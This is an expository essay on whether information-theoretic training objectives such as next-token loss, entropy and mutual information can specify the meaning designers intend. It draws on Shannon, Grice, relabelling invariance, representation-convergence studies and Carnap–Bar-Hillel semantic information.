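# Can information-theoretic objectives capture intended meaning in AI training targets?

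## Basic ideas of information, training objectives and meaning

Information theory is the branch of mathematics that measures how uncertain a source of messages is and how few binary digits are needed to record or transmit its messages. Claude Shannon founded it at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1940s, and much of artificial intelligence now uses training goals drawn from it. An information-theoretic objective is a training goal defined only in terms of probabilities or code lengths. The most familiar example is used in the first stage of training a language model. The model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The more probability it gave to the token that did come next, the better its score.

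The developers of such a system usually want true and helpful answers, but the score measures neither truth nor helpfulness. Suppose someone on a web forum asks whether swallowed chewing gum stays in the stomach for seven years, and most replies wrongly say that it does. On that page, a system that rates the wrong answer as more likely scores better than one that favours the right answer. More generally, the mathematician Geordie Williamson (2026) writes in *AI and humanity's long conversation* that a model fresh from this stage will produce lies and insults about as often as they appear in its training text. Developers then train the model further to make it useful.

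The training target is what the training procedure scores the system on, here the probability of the next token. The intended meaning is what the designers want that target to pick out, including in cases they did not foresee. The question is whether a target built only from probabilities can specify an intended meaning, or whether its construction makes this impossible.

### Measuring information

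The surprisal of an outcome x is the number of bits (binary digits) that an ideal code spends on it, and it grows as the outcome becomes less likely:

s(x) = −log₂ p(x)

An outcome of probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, one of probability one quarter has 2 bits, and a certain outcome has none. Entropy is the average surprisal of a source P:

H(P) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory, Shannon (1948) proved that the entropy formula is the only one, apart from the choice of unit, that meets three modest conditions. The measure must vary continuously with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely outcomes, and, when a choice is broken into two successive choices, equal the weighted sum of its values for those choices. Shannon gave this proof little weight and justified the definition by its implications,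 above all the coding theorem. By that theorem, no code that permits exact recovery can use fewer bits per symbol on average than the entropy, but some codes come arbitrarily close to it.

Take a source that emits A half the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each.

| Symbol | True probability | Surprisal | Codeword | Surprisal under a uniform model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 | 1.585 bits |
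| B | 0.25 | 2 bits | 10 | 1.585 bits |
| C | 0.25 | 2 bits | 11 | 1.585 bits |
| Average | | 1.5 bits | 1.5 digits | 1.585 bits |

The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits, and the code in the fourth column attains it exactly. The last column belongs to someone who does not know the frequencies and treats the three letters as equally likely. Cross-entropy is the average code length when data come from P but the code comes from a model Q:

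H(P, Q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x)

For the uniform model this is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. (No code for single letters has that length, since digits come whole, but 8 digits suffice for any block of five letters, which is already 1.6 per letter.) The excess over the entropy, 0.085 bits, is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, the average penalty for using the wrong model:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)] = H(P, Q) − H(P)

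The KL divergence between two distributions P and Q is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals P. Training does not change the entropy of the text, so it can lower a language model's cross-entropy only by lowering the KL divergence between the text's distribution and the model's.

Mutual information concerns two variables. It is the number of bits that knowing one of them saves, on average, in describing the other:

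I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the average surprisal left in X once Y is known. Shannon's own example is a line that carries 1,000 random binary digits a second and garbles one in a hundred. One might credit the line with 990 bits a second. But the receiver does not know which digits are wrong, and that ignorance costs 81 bits a second, so the true figure is 919. If noise made the received digits independent of the sent ones, half would still come out right by luck, and the mutual information would be zero.

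Description length puts the model itself on the bill. It is the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis M plus the number needed to state the data D with its help:

L(M) + L(D|M)

The first term can greatly increase the total. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind used Llama 2, Meta's language model with seven billion parameters, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9 per cent of its original size. Counting the parameters as part of the message raised the total to about fourteen times the original size. Ordinary next-token loss does not include this term.

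The extreme case of a short description is Kolmogorov complexity, the length ℓ of the shortest program p that makes a fixed computer U output a given string:

K(x) = min {ℓ(p) : U(p) = x}

Entropy is a property of a distribution, whereas Kolmogorov complexity is a property of an individual string and requires no distribution. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) develops this contrast. However, no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

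### Why prediction and compression are one task

The table shows that probabilities determine code lengths. The reverse also holds, since a codeword of ℓ digits implies a probability of 2^−ℓ for its symbol. For example, the codewords 0, 10 and 11 imply probabilities of one half, one quarter and one quarter. A better predictor therefore gives a shorter code.

Arithmetic coding turns this into a procedure for messages of any length. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities, so that A gets 0 to 0.5, B gets 0.5 to 0.75 and C gets the rest. To encode the message BA, it keeps B's interval and divides it again in the same proportions, so A's share runs from 0.5 to 0.625. The width of this final interval, one eighth, is the probability the model gave to the whole message. Three binary digits, 100, are enough to identify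 the interval. With a language model, the proportions change at every step because each prediction depends on the text so far, but the procedure is the same. The decoder runs the same model and retraces the divisions to recover the message.

The resulting code length is the sum of the surprisals of the successive tokens, to within a digit or two. Its average over the data is the cross-entropy, which is also the training loss. So, as Delétang and colleagues observe, current language-model training already uses a maximum-compression objective. In practice, the conversion works even on unfamiliar material. In their experiments, Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained mainly on text, compressed image patches to 43.4 per cent of their raw size, compared with 58.5 per cent for PNG, not counting the model's parameters. Some evaluators now grade models by code length too. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) ranks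 them by the ideal code length of documents relative to the documents' size on disk.

*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves how closely prediction and compression correspond when both run efficiently. Any next-token predictor yields a compressor whose expected excess length over the entropy is at most two bits more than the predictor's excess loss, counted over a complete sample and not per token. Conversely, a compressor yields an equally good predictor if it is monotone, meaning that its codewords keep the alphabetical order of the messages. Without this condition, the converse fails if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, as most cryptographers believe they do. For example, a string may consist of random-looking digits followed by the short seed from which a generator produced them. A compressor can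 process the whole string and store only the seed, but a left-to-right predictor must predict the digits before it reaches the seed, when they look like pure noise. The slogan that prediction is compression is therefore right about language models and arithmetic coding, but too strong for compressors in general.

Information theory has been applied to language from the start. Shannon generated imitations of English by picking a random word in a book, opening the book at another page, reading until that word appeared, and writing down the word after it. He then repeated the process with the new word. The output includes the grammatical phrase "attack on an English writer", even though each word was chosen using only the one before it. Modern models use thousands of tokens of context, and *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports that average code length keeps falling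 as the context grows, with no plateau in any of four models. Statistical structure at that range includes topic, plot and argument, which is one reason to doubt that a purely statistical score can capture only surface features of language.

### What Shannon left out

Shannon deliberately excluded meaning on the first page of "A Mathematical Theory of Communication". He granted that messages often refer to things, but wrote that these "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem". They are irrelevant because an engineer who builds a telegraph does not know which message a customer will choose and must provide for all of them, so the design depends on the set of possible messages and their probabilities.

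The mathematician Warren Weaver made the exclusion into a scheme. In an essay that introduced the theory to a wider public, Weaver (1949), in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, distinguished three levels of problem:

- **Level A, the technical problem:** how accurately can symbols be transmitted?
- **Level B, the semantic problem:** how precisely do the symbols convey the desired meaning?
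- **Level C, the effectiveness problem:** how well does the received meaning affect conduct in the desired way?

Shannon information belongs to level A. If a sender must choose between the full text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes", and both are equally likely, the choice carries one bit whichever is sent. Next-token loss is also a level A quantity, but the developers' goal of true and helpful answers belongs to levels B and C.

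Weaver warned that the engineering of communication may matter to meaning even if meaning does not matter to the engineering. Part of his argument is solid, since a message cannot convey any meaning that its signal cannot carry. The rest is conjecture. He imagined a "semantic receiver" that would match the statistics of a message to those of its audience, and he thought the mathematics of sequences was promising for studying how context influences meaning, but he offered no theorem about either.

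### Senses of meaning

"Meaning" covers several things that an objective might capture or miss. One is the relation between words and the world. The word "Paris" refers to a city, and the sentence "The pharmacy closes at six" is true under some conditions and false under others. Many philosophers take semantics to be the study of reference and truth conditions, according to the survey by PhilPapers. Theories of semantic information start from reference and truth conditions, and try to measure the information a message carries about the world rather than how surprising the message is.

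Another sense of meaning is what a person means by saying something. In *Meaning*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1957) distinguished this from natural meaning, as when spots mean measles, which implies that the patient has measles. Three rings on a bus's bell have nonnatural meaning: they mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor is mistaken. Grice explained nonnatural meaning through intentions. Roughly, a speaker means something by an utterance when the speaker intends it to produce an effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), a driver flashes her headlights at an unlit car at night. She wants the other driver to believe that his lights are off, and to believe it partly because he sees that she wants him to.

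The last clause excludes cases where the evidence would persuade on its own. If Grice shows Mr X a photograph of his wife with another man, the picture would persuade Mr X even if he had found it by accident, so showing it to him means nothing in the nonnatural sense. A drawing of the same scene would persuade Mr X only if he took it as an attempt to tell him something. Grice's account has needed repair since, and even Grice, in his later work, did not keep the simple form of his suggestion that the standing meaning of sentences reduces to speakers' intentions. The distinction between what words mean and what a speaker means by them has lasted better.

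When a designer means a training target to select something, "means" has a different sense, that of intending. Grice put "A means to do so-and-so" on the natural side of his division, apart from meaning something by an utterance. In one of his examples, he gets rid of a greedy visitor by throwing a pound note out of the window. The visitor leaves because of the money, and his recognition of the purpose plays no part. Ordinary training is similar in that the loss changes the parameters whether or not anything in the system represents what the designers wanted. A designer's intention can therefore fail without any misunderstanding, because the procedure correctly optimises the wrong target.

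### Three questions about an objective

With these senses apart, the charge that information-theoretic objectives ignore meaning divides into separate questions:

1. Does the formula refer to meaning?
2. Can a system trained on it acquire meaning?
3. Is its optimum what the designer meant?

None of the formulas for the measures above refers to meaning. They use probabilities or code lengths, and renaming the symbols one for one leaves every probability, and so every value in the table, unchanged.

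A system trained on such a formula may still acquire meaning, because the formula specifies only what to reward, not what the system contains. Williamson gives the example of a page from an algebraic geometry textbook with one symbol of a proof hidden. A reader who knows only the style of such books can guess that the symbol names a point, while one who follows the geometry can say almost certainly which point. The loss rewards the second reader more, although its formula contains no geometry. Williamson concludes that a very good next-token predictor must have some sort of understanding. The example does not quite establish this, because a system that had memorised the page would do as well, and because following a proof may fall short of using words to refer to things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* explains that philosophers separate the question of what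 expressions mean from the question of how they come to mean it. Only an answer to the second question could settle what a predictor's symbols stand for. But the example does show that the absence of meaning from a training formula is not enough to conclude that the trained system lacks it.

The optimum can differ from what the designer meant, as the source with three symbols shows. Let A be a popular false answer to some question, B the true answer and C an admission of ignorance, with the same frequencies in the training text as before. The cross-entropy is lowest, at 1.5 bits, when the model reproduces those frequencies and so gives the false answer half the time. A model that gave the true answer 98 per cent probability and each alternative 1 per cent would have a loss of about 5 bits. Larger models and more data bring the loss closer to its minimum without changing where the minimum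 lies.

Now suppose that better-informed people wrote the text, so that A is the true answer and B the false one. The numbers are the same and the formula still does not refer to truth, but the most probable answer is now the one the designers wanted. If the writers had given only true answers, the optimum for that question would be a truthful system. How well the optimum matches the designers' intention depends on how the text was produced, which the formula does not represent.

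Acquiring meaning does not guarantee that the training objective has the right optimum. A system might represent the true answer and still produce a popular wrong one because the loss favours it. Conversely, a simple spelling corrector can do what its designers meant, even though nobody supposes that it understands the words.

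## Why information measures ignore what symbols stand for

A relabelling is a one-to-one renaming of symbols or states that leaves all probabilities in place. No relabelling can change an entropy or a mutual information, and the proof takes a few lines. Let f rename the values of X and let g rename the values of Y. The renamed pair has the old probabilities under new names:

P(f(X) = f(x), g(Y) = g(y)) = P(X = x, Y = y)

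Entropy is a sum with one term for each value, and the terms contain only probabilities. Renaming can change the order of the terms but not their total, so X, Y and the pair (X, Y) all keep their entropies. Mutual information is a combination of these three entropies, so it keeps its value too:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

A hypothetical plant is safe half the time and dangerous the other half, and its alarm matches its state in 90 per cent of cases.

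| | Alarm off | Alarm on |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Dangerous | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Before anyone looks at the alarm, the state has an entropy of 1 bit. Either reading leaves one state with a probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.1, which is 0.469 bits of remaining uncertainty, so the state and the alarm share 0.531 bits. Rewiring the alarm so that it is on where it used to be off swaps the columns of the table. Each reading still leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, and the state and the alarm still share 0.531 bits, even though the alarm is now off in nine out of ten emergencies.

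An engineer who trained an alarm only to maximise its mutual information with the state could end up with either device. The measure gives both the same value because they are equally useful to someone who knows the wiring. Accuracy distinguishes them, at 90 per cent and 10 per cent, but the engineer must first decide that "on" means "dangerous" before anyone can compute it.

### Tokens, programs and hidden factors

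The next-token loss does not depend on what tokens stand for either. A language model handles tokens as arbitrarily numbered entries in a vocabulary. If "hot" and "cold", along with many other pairs of tokens, were swapped throughout a training corpus, any model of the original corpus could be adapted by swapping the matching rows in its input and output embedding tables. The new model would give every altered text the probability that the old model gave the original, so the two cross-entropies would be equal. Training would not favor either version, provided that the random starting weights are drawn the same way for all tokens.

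Mutual information, as in the alarm example, leaves the learner free to choose its labels, but next-token loss on a fixed corpus penalises a model that writes "cold" where the corpus has "hot". The loss therefore determines which token to produce, but not what the token stands for, because people who use "hot" for low temperatures could have honestly written the altered corpus.

With Kolmogorov complexity, the arbitrary choice is the programming language. A program written for one universal computer will run on another if an interpreter precedes it. So, for two such computers U and W, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, recall, there is a constant C, the same for every string x, such that

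|K_U(x) − K_W(x)| ≤ C

For very long strings the constant hardly matters, but it can determine which of two particular hypotheses counts as simpler. For any string x, however complicated, there is a machine W that prints x and stops if its program begins with 0, and runs the rest of the program on U if the program begins with 1. On W, x has a complexity of one bit, and every other string's complexity is at most one bit higher than on U. A ranking by simplicity therefore depends on a prior choice of language, which matters to anyone who hopes that simplicity will pick out the intended goal.

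In *Interpretable Measures of Conceptual Similarity by Complexity-Constrained Descriptive Auto-Encoding*, Achille, Ver Steeg and colleagues (2024) prove that a sufficiently general language makes all things equally similar, so it cannot provide a neutral notion of what two things have in common. Their decoder is a model that assigns a probability to an image or a text, given a description of it. Two samples are similar if short descriptions of one fit the other equally well. By their theorem, if the decoder is powerful enough to optimise perfectly while it scores a sample, the distance between any two samples is zero. Roughly, such a decoder can work out the best account of each sample without the description, so the description adds nothing.

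The theorem means that a useful measure of similarity needs a restricted language, which someone has to choose, but not that all restricted languages are equally good. Achille and colleagues choose English captions, written by a trained model. The caption "Italian car brand" fits both a photograph of a red Fiat 500 and one of a Ferrari, so the distance between the two images grows only as the captions become longer and more specific. On a benchmark of image pairs, this measure has a rank correlation of 0.81 with human judgements, against 0.72 for CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. The choice of prompt also changes the result. Given a photograph of Notre-Dame, a pointillist painting of Notre-Dame and a pointillist painting of a boat on the Seine, the measure puts the two images of Notre-Dame closest when the prompt asks for content, and the two paintings closest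 when it asks for style. Both results are reasonable, and only the user knows which one is relevant.

Relabelling also frustrates attempts to discover the separate factors behind a set of data. Let z₁ be the size of an object in a picture and z₂ its brightness, and suppose that they are independent and that each follows a standard Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

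Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Since u² + v² = z₁² + z₂², the density has the same form in the new variables, so u and v are also independent standard Gaussians. But u and v each mix size with brightness. If one program draws pictures from size and brightness, a second program can take u and v, undo the rotation and then draw the same way. The two programs produce the same pictures with the same probabilities, so no score that depends only on the pictures and on the independence of the factors can rank the program with the meaningful factors higher. The factors are therefore not identifiable, meaning that the data and the objective do not determine them uniquely.

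Francesco Locatello and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a general version of this. Any two or more independent factors can be transformed in infinitely many ways that mix every factor with every other but keep the distribution of the data the same. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found no reliable way to select the ones with well-separated factors without using labels. Further assumptions can help. If the data are a linear mixture of independent factors, at most one of them Gaussian, a learner can recover the factors, though not their order or scale. The conditions that define natural latents (summary variables that make the parts of a system independent of one another) are another attempt to remove this ambiguity.

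### Newman's objection

Philosophers met a similar difficulty in the 1920s. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that science reveals only the structure of the world outside our minds: how its elements are related, but not what the elements or the relations are in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman replied in the journal *Mind* in 1928 that any collection with the right number of members can have any given structure. For example, a teacup, the Moon, a tax form and a whale can have the structure of four items in a row, each related to the next. We can list them in any order and define R as the relation between each item and the one after it. R counts as a relation because logicians treat any set of pairs as one. So saying that the world has a certain structure tells us little more than how many things it contains. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

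If a trained model's only tie to the world is that something in the world has the same pattern of relations as its tokens, the tokens could be about almost any large enough collection of things. The usual answer is to count only certain relations, such as causation or nearness in time. This restriction is sensible, but it adds something to the structure, because the pattern does not determine which relations count.

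Newman's construction relies on the freedom to invent a relation after seeing the pattern. A learner comparing two sets of statistics that are both fixed in advance doesn't have that freedom, so structure may determine much more about what the symbols stand for.

### How far structure can fix the labels

The alarm example is unusually symmetrical, because swapping the values of both the state and the alarm leaves the table unchanged. If the plant is instead dangerous only 10 per cent of the time, an alarm that is right in 90 per cent of cases is on 18 per cent of the time. Someone with a log of two unlabelled readings can then infer that the rarer one goes with danger, provided they know separately that danger is rare and that the alarm tracks it this well. The mutual information is still the same for both wirings, but the full distribution reveals which one is in use.

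So an information measure can stay the same when symbols are relabelled, even if the labels can be recovered from the data. A language has tens of thousands of words that differ in how often they occur and which words they appear near, and there may be hardly any way to rename them that produces the same statistics. If so, there is only one good way to match the words in two unlabelled sets of statistics about the same subject.

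Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tested this on text embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents a passage so that similar passages lie close together. Different models use different coordinates. For two models built on different base networks, the two embeddings of a single passage are usually almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity near zero. Jha and colleagues trained a translator on a million embeddings from each of two models. The embeddings came from separate sets of passages, so the translator never had a matched pair. The training procedure required four things of it:

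- translated vectors should be hard to distinguish from real ones in the target space;
- a vector sent into the translator's shared space and straight back should survive;
- a vector sent to the other model's space and back should return to its starting point;
- distances between passages should carry over.

The test was to translate the embedding of a new passage and find its nearest neighbour among 8,192 candidates in the target space. Across twenty directed pairs of models, the nearest neighbour was the right passage 82 to 100 per cent of the time. In six of these pairs, the models shared a base network, and searching with the untranslated vectors worked just as well. In the other fourteen, searching with the untranslated vectors almost never found the right passage.

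The translation method is also fragile. Because training was unstable, Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs for each pair of models, and removing any one of several components they tested reduced the success rate to zero. Translators trained on Wikipedia-based questions and answers were 1 to 60 per cent accurate on medical records when translating between models with different base networks. Translation to and from CLIP, whose training included images, succeeded between 0 and 72 per cent of the time.

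The experiment shows that structure alone can match one model's representation of a passage to another's, but matching them does not by itself connect either one to the world. Jha and colleagues could interpret the translated vectors because they could use the target model on texts whose meaning they already knew. They then recovered some content from up to 80 per cent of a sample of emails, using only the embeddings. If nobody could interpret either model's vectors, the translation would only map one set of uninterpreted vectors to another.

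A more ambitious proposal is that models trained on different kinds of data converge because they all model the same world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, support it with an argument that turns relabelling invariance to advantage. They imagine a world of discrete events that a camera records as images and a writer records as sentences, with exactly one image and one sentence for each event. Both records are then relabellings of the events. If two events often occur close together, their images do so equally often, and so do their sentences. Certain learners, trained to tell observations that occur close together from observations paired at random, end up with representations in which similarity equals pointwise mutual information, up to a constant:

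similarity(a, b) = log [P(a | b)/P(a)] + constant

Here P(a | b) is the probability of finding a near b. Relabelling preserves these probabilities, so the image learner and the text learner arrive at the same pattern of similarities. For the same reason, neither learner can use the probabilities to identify what its symbols stand for.

Real images and sentences do not correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues give the example "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to show in a photograph. Whether the convergence survives therefore has to be tested. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions, found each item's nearest neighbours in a vision model and in a language model, and measured the overlap. Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether this is strong or weak agreement.

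Gröger, Wen and Brbić later narrowed the claim in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). They point out that larger models can look more alike by chance, because their representations have more dimensions and they offer more layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and counted only the similarity that exceeded what shuffling produced. For measures that compare overall geometry, the link between similarity and language ability then weakened a great deal, with the correlation falling from 0.86 to 0.45 in one common measure. For the overlap of nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that the representations of different models increasingly have the same items as neighbours, but not the same distances between items.

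In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply that this agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each model, they drew the shortest network of links joining all 1,024 items, then compared which links appeared. All 204 pairs of vision and language models shared more links than chance would produce, and larger models generally shared more. The models agreed much less on distances. When a 1 per cent mismatch in length reduced a shared link's weight by almost two-thirds, less than 6 per cent of the original agreement remained.

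The most damaging result comes from *Back into Plato's Cave*, in which Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 pictures to 15 million. The overlap between vision and language models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the small collection, two models may return the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a large one, they may each find a good neighbour by different standards. For example, a vision model may retrieve a car in the same pose as the one in the query, while a language model retrieves a caption about the same make of car. Agreement held steady only when the neighbourhood grew with the collection, to 1 per cent of all items. It did not decline between models trained on the same kind of data. Gröger and colleagues and You and colleagues both used the small collection for their main image and text comparisons, so neither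 study shows that fine-grained agreement persists in large collections.

Structure therefore seems able to establish many correspondences between models that read similar text, and to match broad categories between images and text. It is less reliable for finer distinctions, which designers often care about. For example, a system that judges whether two photographs show the same car must ignore pose, but the statistics of images do not single out that standard.

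### Observers with limited computing power

All the invariance results so far ignore the cost of undoing a relabelling. Encryption is a relabelling too, since each message has its own encrypted form and the key reverses the process, yet an encrypted message is useless to a reader without the key. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built a measure that reflects this. They fix a set V of permitted predictors and define the information that X provides about Y as the improvement that the best predictor in V can make by using X:

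I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprisal that any predictor in V achieves when it has X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without X. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X) is Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only ordinary methods of processing language, an unencrypted text may provide plenty of information about its topic, while its encrypted form provides almost none.

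Renaming states can change the usable information without changing the mutual information, as an example with four states shows. Let a and b be independent fair coin tosses, coded as 0 or 1, and let Y be 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. The mutual information between the pair (a, b) and Y is 1 bit, because the pair determines Y. But a predictor that only converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability can do no better than guess, so the usable information for such predictors is zero. Suppose we rename the states by replacing b with Y, so that each pair (a, b) becomes (a, Y). The renaming is one to one, because a and Y together determine b. The mutual information is still 1 bit, but Y is now one of the inputs, so the usable information rises to 1 bit.

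*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that Shannon's measure is symmetrical, whereas the information usable from one variable to another generally differs from the information usable in reverse. One-way functions are extreme cases of this difference.

Finzi and colleagues apply a similar limit to description length. Among all probability models P that run within a time limit T, they take the one that minimises the expected description length:

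P* = arg min {|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]}

They call the length of this best model, |P*|, the epiplexity of the data, and the remaining term the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is meant to measure the structure that an observer with limited time can learn, and time-bounded entropy what looks random to that observer. If a cryptographic generator stretches a random seed of k bits into n bits, the output has a Shannon entropy of only k bits, because the seed determines it. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to polynomial time, the output's time-bounded entropy is close to n and its epiplexity is close to a constant, so it looks like noise and contains almost nothing to learn.

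They also trained models on records of chess games in two formats. One listed the moves and then the final position, and the other put the final position first. Changing the format is a one-to-one renaming of whole records, so it cannot affect their Shannon entropy. With enough computing power, however, the models trained on the position-first format had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. A plausible reason is that playing the moves forward gives the position directly, whereas working back from the position to the moves requires a richer understanding of the game.

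These measures are therefore a real exception to relabelling invariance, and a better guide to what a trained system can extract from its data. But they help little with the alarm, because they detect how hard a relabelling is to undo, and exchanging "on" and "off" is very easy to undo. If the permitted predictors include a version of every rule with "on" and "off" exchanged, the two alarms have exactly the same usable information. Finzi and colleagues prove a similar limit for their own measure, epiplexity: if a short, fast program can undo a renaming, the renaming adds at most about the length of that program to the total description, given the extra time to run it. The mistakes that worry a designer, such as a reversed sign or two exchanged categories, can be just as easy to undo. Finzi and colleagues also acknowledge that epiplexity does not depend on whether the learnable structure is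 relevant to any particular task.

### Meaning supplied by hand

Designers can make an information measure respect meaning by grouping strings that mean the same thing before computing it, as Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues did in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). Suppose a language model, asked for the capital of France, answers "Paris" with probability 0.4, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "Rome" with probability 0.2. The entropy over these strings is 1.522 bits, which suggests considerable uncertainty. If the first two strings are counted as one answer, the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy falls to 0.722 bits.

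Both calculations use the same entropy formula. The results differ because Farquhar and colleagues sample several answers, use a separate language model to group those that imply one another in the context of the question, and compute the entropy over the groups. High entropy is a sign that the model that gave the answers may be making them up. If the separate model wrongly put "Paris" and "It's Paris" in different groups, the entropy would go back to 1.522.

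Relabelling the groups still leaves semantic entropy unchanged. A model that answered "Rome" with probability 0.8 and "Paris" with probability 0.2 would also score 0.722 bits, and one that always answered "Rome" would score zero. The judge checks only whether answers mean the same thing, not whether they are true, so the method can catch answers that vary arbitrarily but will miss an error that the model repeats every time.

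In *Conceptizer*, Zheng and Shani (2026) add synonymy to the training objective. After the words "practice the following sun", one of their models gave "safety" and "protection" a probability of 32 per cent each. The text continued with "safety", so ordinary training would lower the probability of "protection" as if it were a mistake. To avoid this, Zheng and Shani built a vocabulary of 9,061 concepts, each a set of words that can replace one another in some context. They drew candidate synonyms from two language models and WordNet, a hand-made dictionary of word relations, then used a third language model to select those that fitted each sentence. During training, a second loss compares the model's probabilities for concepts with a target built from the selected synonyms. Exchanging tokens in the corpus without updating the concept vocabulary would change this loss, because the vocabulary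 groups particular words together.

Zheng and Shani used this method to further train nine existing models of one to eight billion parameters. They compared the resulting models with the originals, with models given further ordinary training, and with models given randomly chosen synonyms. At held-out places where the method supplied a concept, it gave the accepted synonyms 2.2 to 3.1 times the probability that further ordinary training did. It scored best on science questions in eight of the nine models, and likewise on sentiment tests. It beat further ordinary training by only 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points on science and 0.5 to 1.0 on sentiment, and showed no consistent gain on common-sense questions. Prediction over all text became slightly worse. In the smallest Llama model, perplexity (the effective number of equally likely next tokens) was 19.3, compared with 17.9 after ordinary training.

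The better test scores probably do not come from meaning. Zheng and Shani reached comparable scores when they put the extra weight on the word that actually occurred and used no synonyms. The clearest effect of the concepts is on the synonyms themselves, but the same model chose the synonyms for both training and evaluation. The result shows that a training loss can incorporate a table of meanings, and that the trained model will then follow the table, including any mistakes in it.

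## What philosophers add to information to obtain meaning

An information measure can use a table of synonyms to count different expressions as equal, but whoever draws up the table must already know what the expressions mean. Since the 1950s philosophers have tried to explain where meaning comes from, usually by adding something to probabilities: possible worlds, truth, laws of nature, biological function, how a receiver uses a signal, or survival. A good account should allow for error, since beliefs and statements can be false. It should also distinguish the hypothetical plant's two alarms, which both carry 0.531 bits of information about the plant's state, although one is on in most emergencies and the other is off.

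### Possible worlds

The logicians Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1952) presented the first detailed theory in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, four years after Shannon's paper. They complained that people kept drawing conclusions about meaning from Shannon's theory, which officially excluded it. Their own theory starts with a simple language that has names for a few individuals and words for a few properties. A state-description specifies which individuals have which properties, and so describes one possible world completely. The information in a sentence consists of the worlds it rules out. In their running example, a census records whether each of three people is male or female and young or old, which makes 64 possible worlds. The sentence "a is male and young, and b is female and young" rules out 60 of them, leaving the four that differ only in the third person's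 sex and age.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel measure the amount of information in two ways:

cont(s) = 1 − p(s)

inf(s) = −log₂ p(s)

Here p(s) is the logical probability of the sentence s. In the simplest version, this is the share of possible worlds where s is true. Three independent yes-or-no facts, A, B and C, give eight worlds.

| Sentence | Worlds left open | cont | inf |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or not A | 8 | 0 | 0 bits |
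| A or B or C | 7 | 0.125 | 0.193 bits |
| A | 4 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| A and B | 2 | 0.75 | 2 bits |
| A and B and C | 1 | 0.875 | 3 bits |
| A and not A | 0 | 1 | infinite |

Carnap and Bar-Hillel kept both measures because their intuitions about the amount of information conflict. Suppose a receiver learns a series of independent facts, each with probability 1/2. Under cont, the first counts as 1/2, the next as 1/4 and the next as 1/8, which seems wrong for unrelated facts. Under inf, each carries 1 bit. But inf also allows two sentences to carry more information together than the sum of what they carry separately. Suppose a thing belongs to one of 64 equally likely kinds. One sentence narrows the kinds to 32, and another narrows them to a different 32, with only one kind in both groups. Each sentence carries 1 bit, but together they identify the kind and carry 6 bits.

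The formula for inf is Shannon's surprisal with logical probability in place of how often a source emits a message. A sentence's logical probability is how much of the space of possibilities it leaves open. People rarely say "the plant is safe or it isn't", so the sentence has a high surprisal, but its inf is zero because it rules nothing out.

Someone still has to decide how much weight each world gets. Carnap and Bar-Hillel point out that giving every world equal weight, which looks neutral, makes it impossible to learn about the future from experience. If there are a thousand swans, each white or not, then exactly two possible worlds have white swans in the first 999 places, and the last swan is white in only one of them. After 999 white swans, the chance that the next is white would still be one half. Learning from experience requires giving extra weight to uniform worlds, and logic does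 not determine how much.

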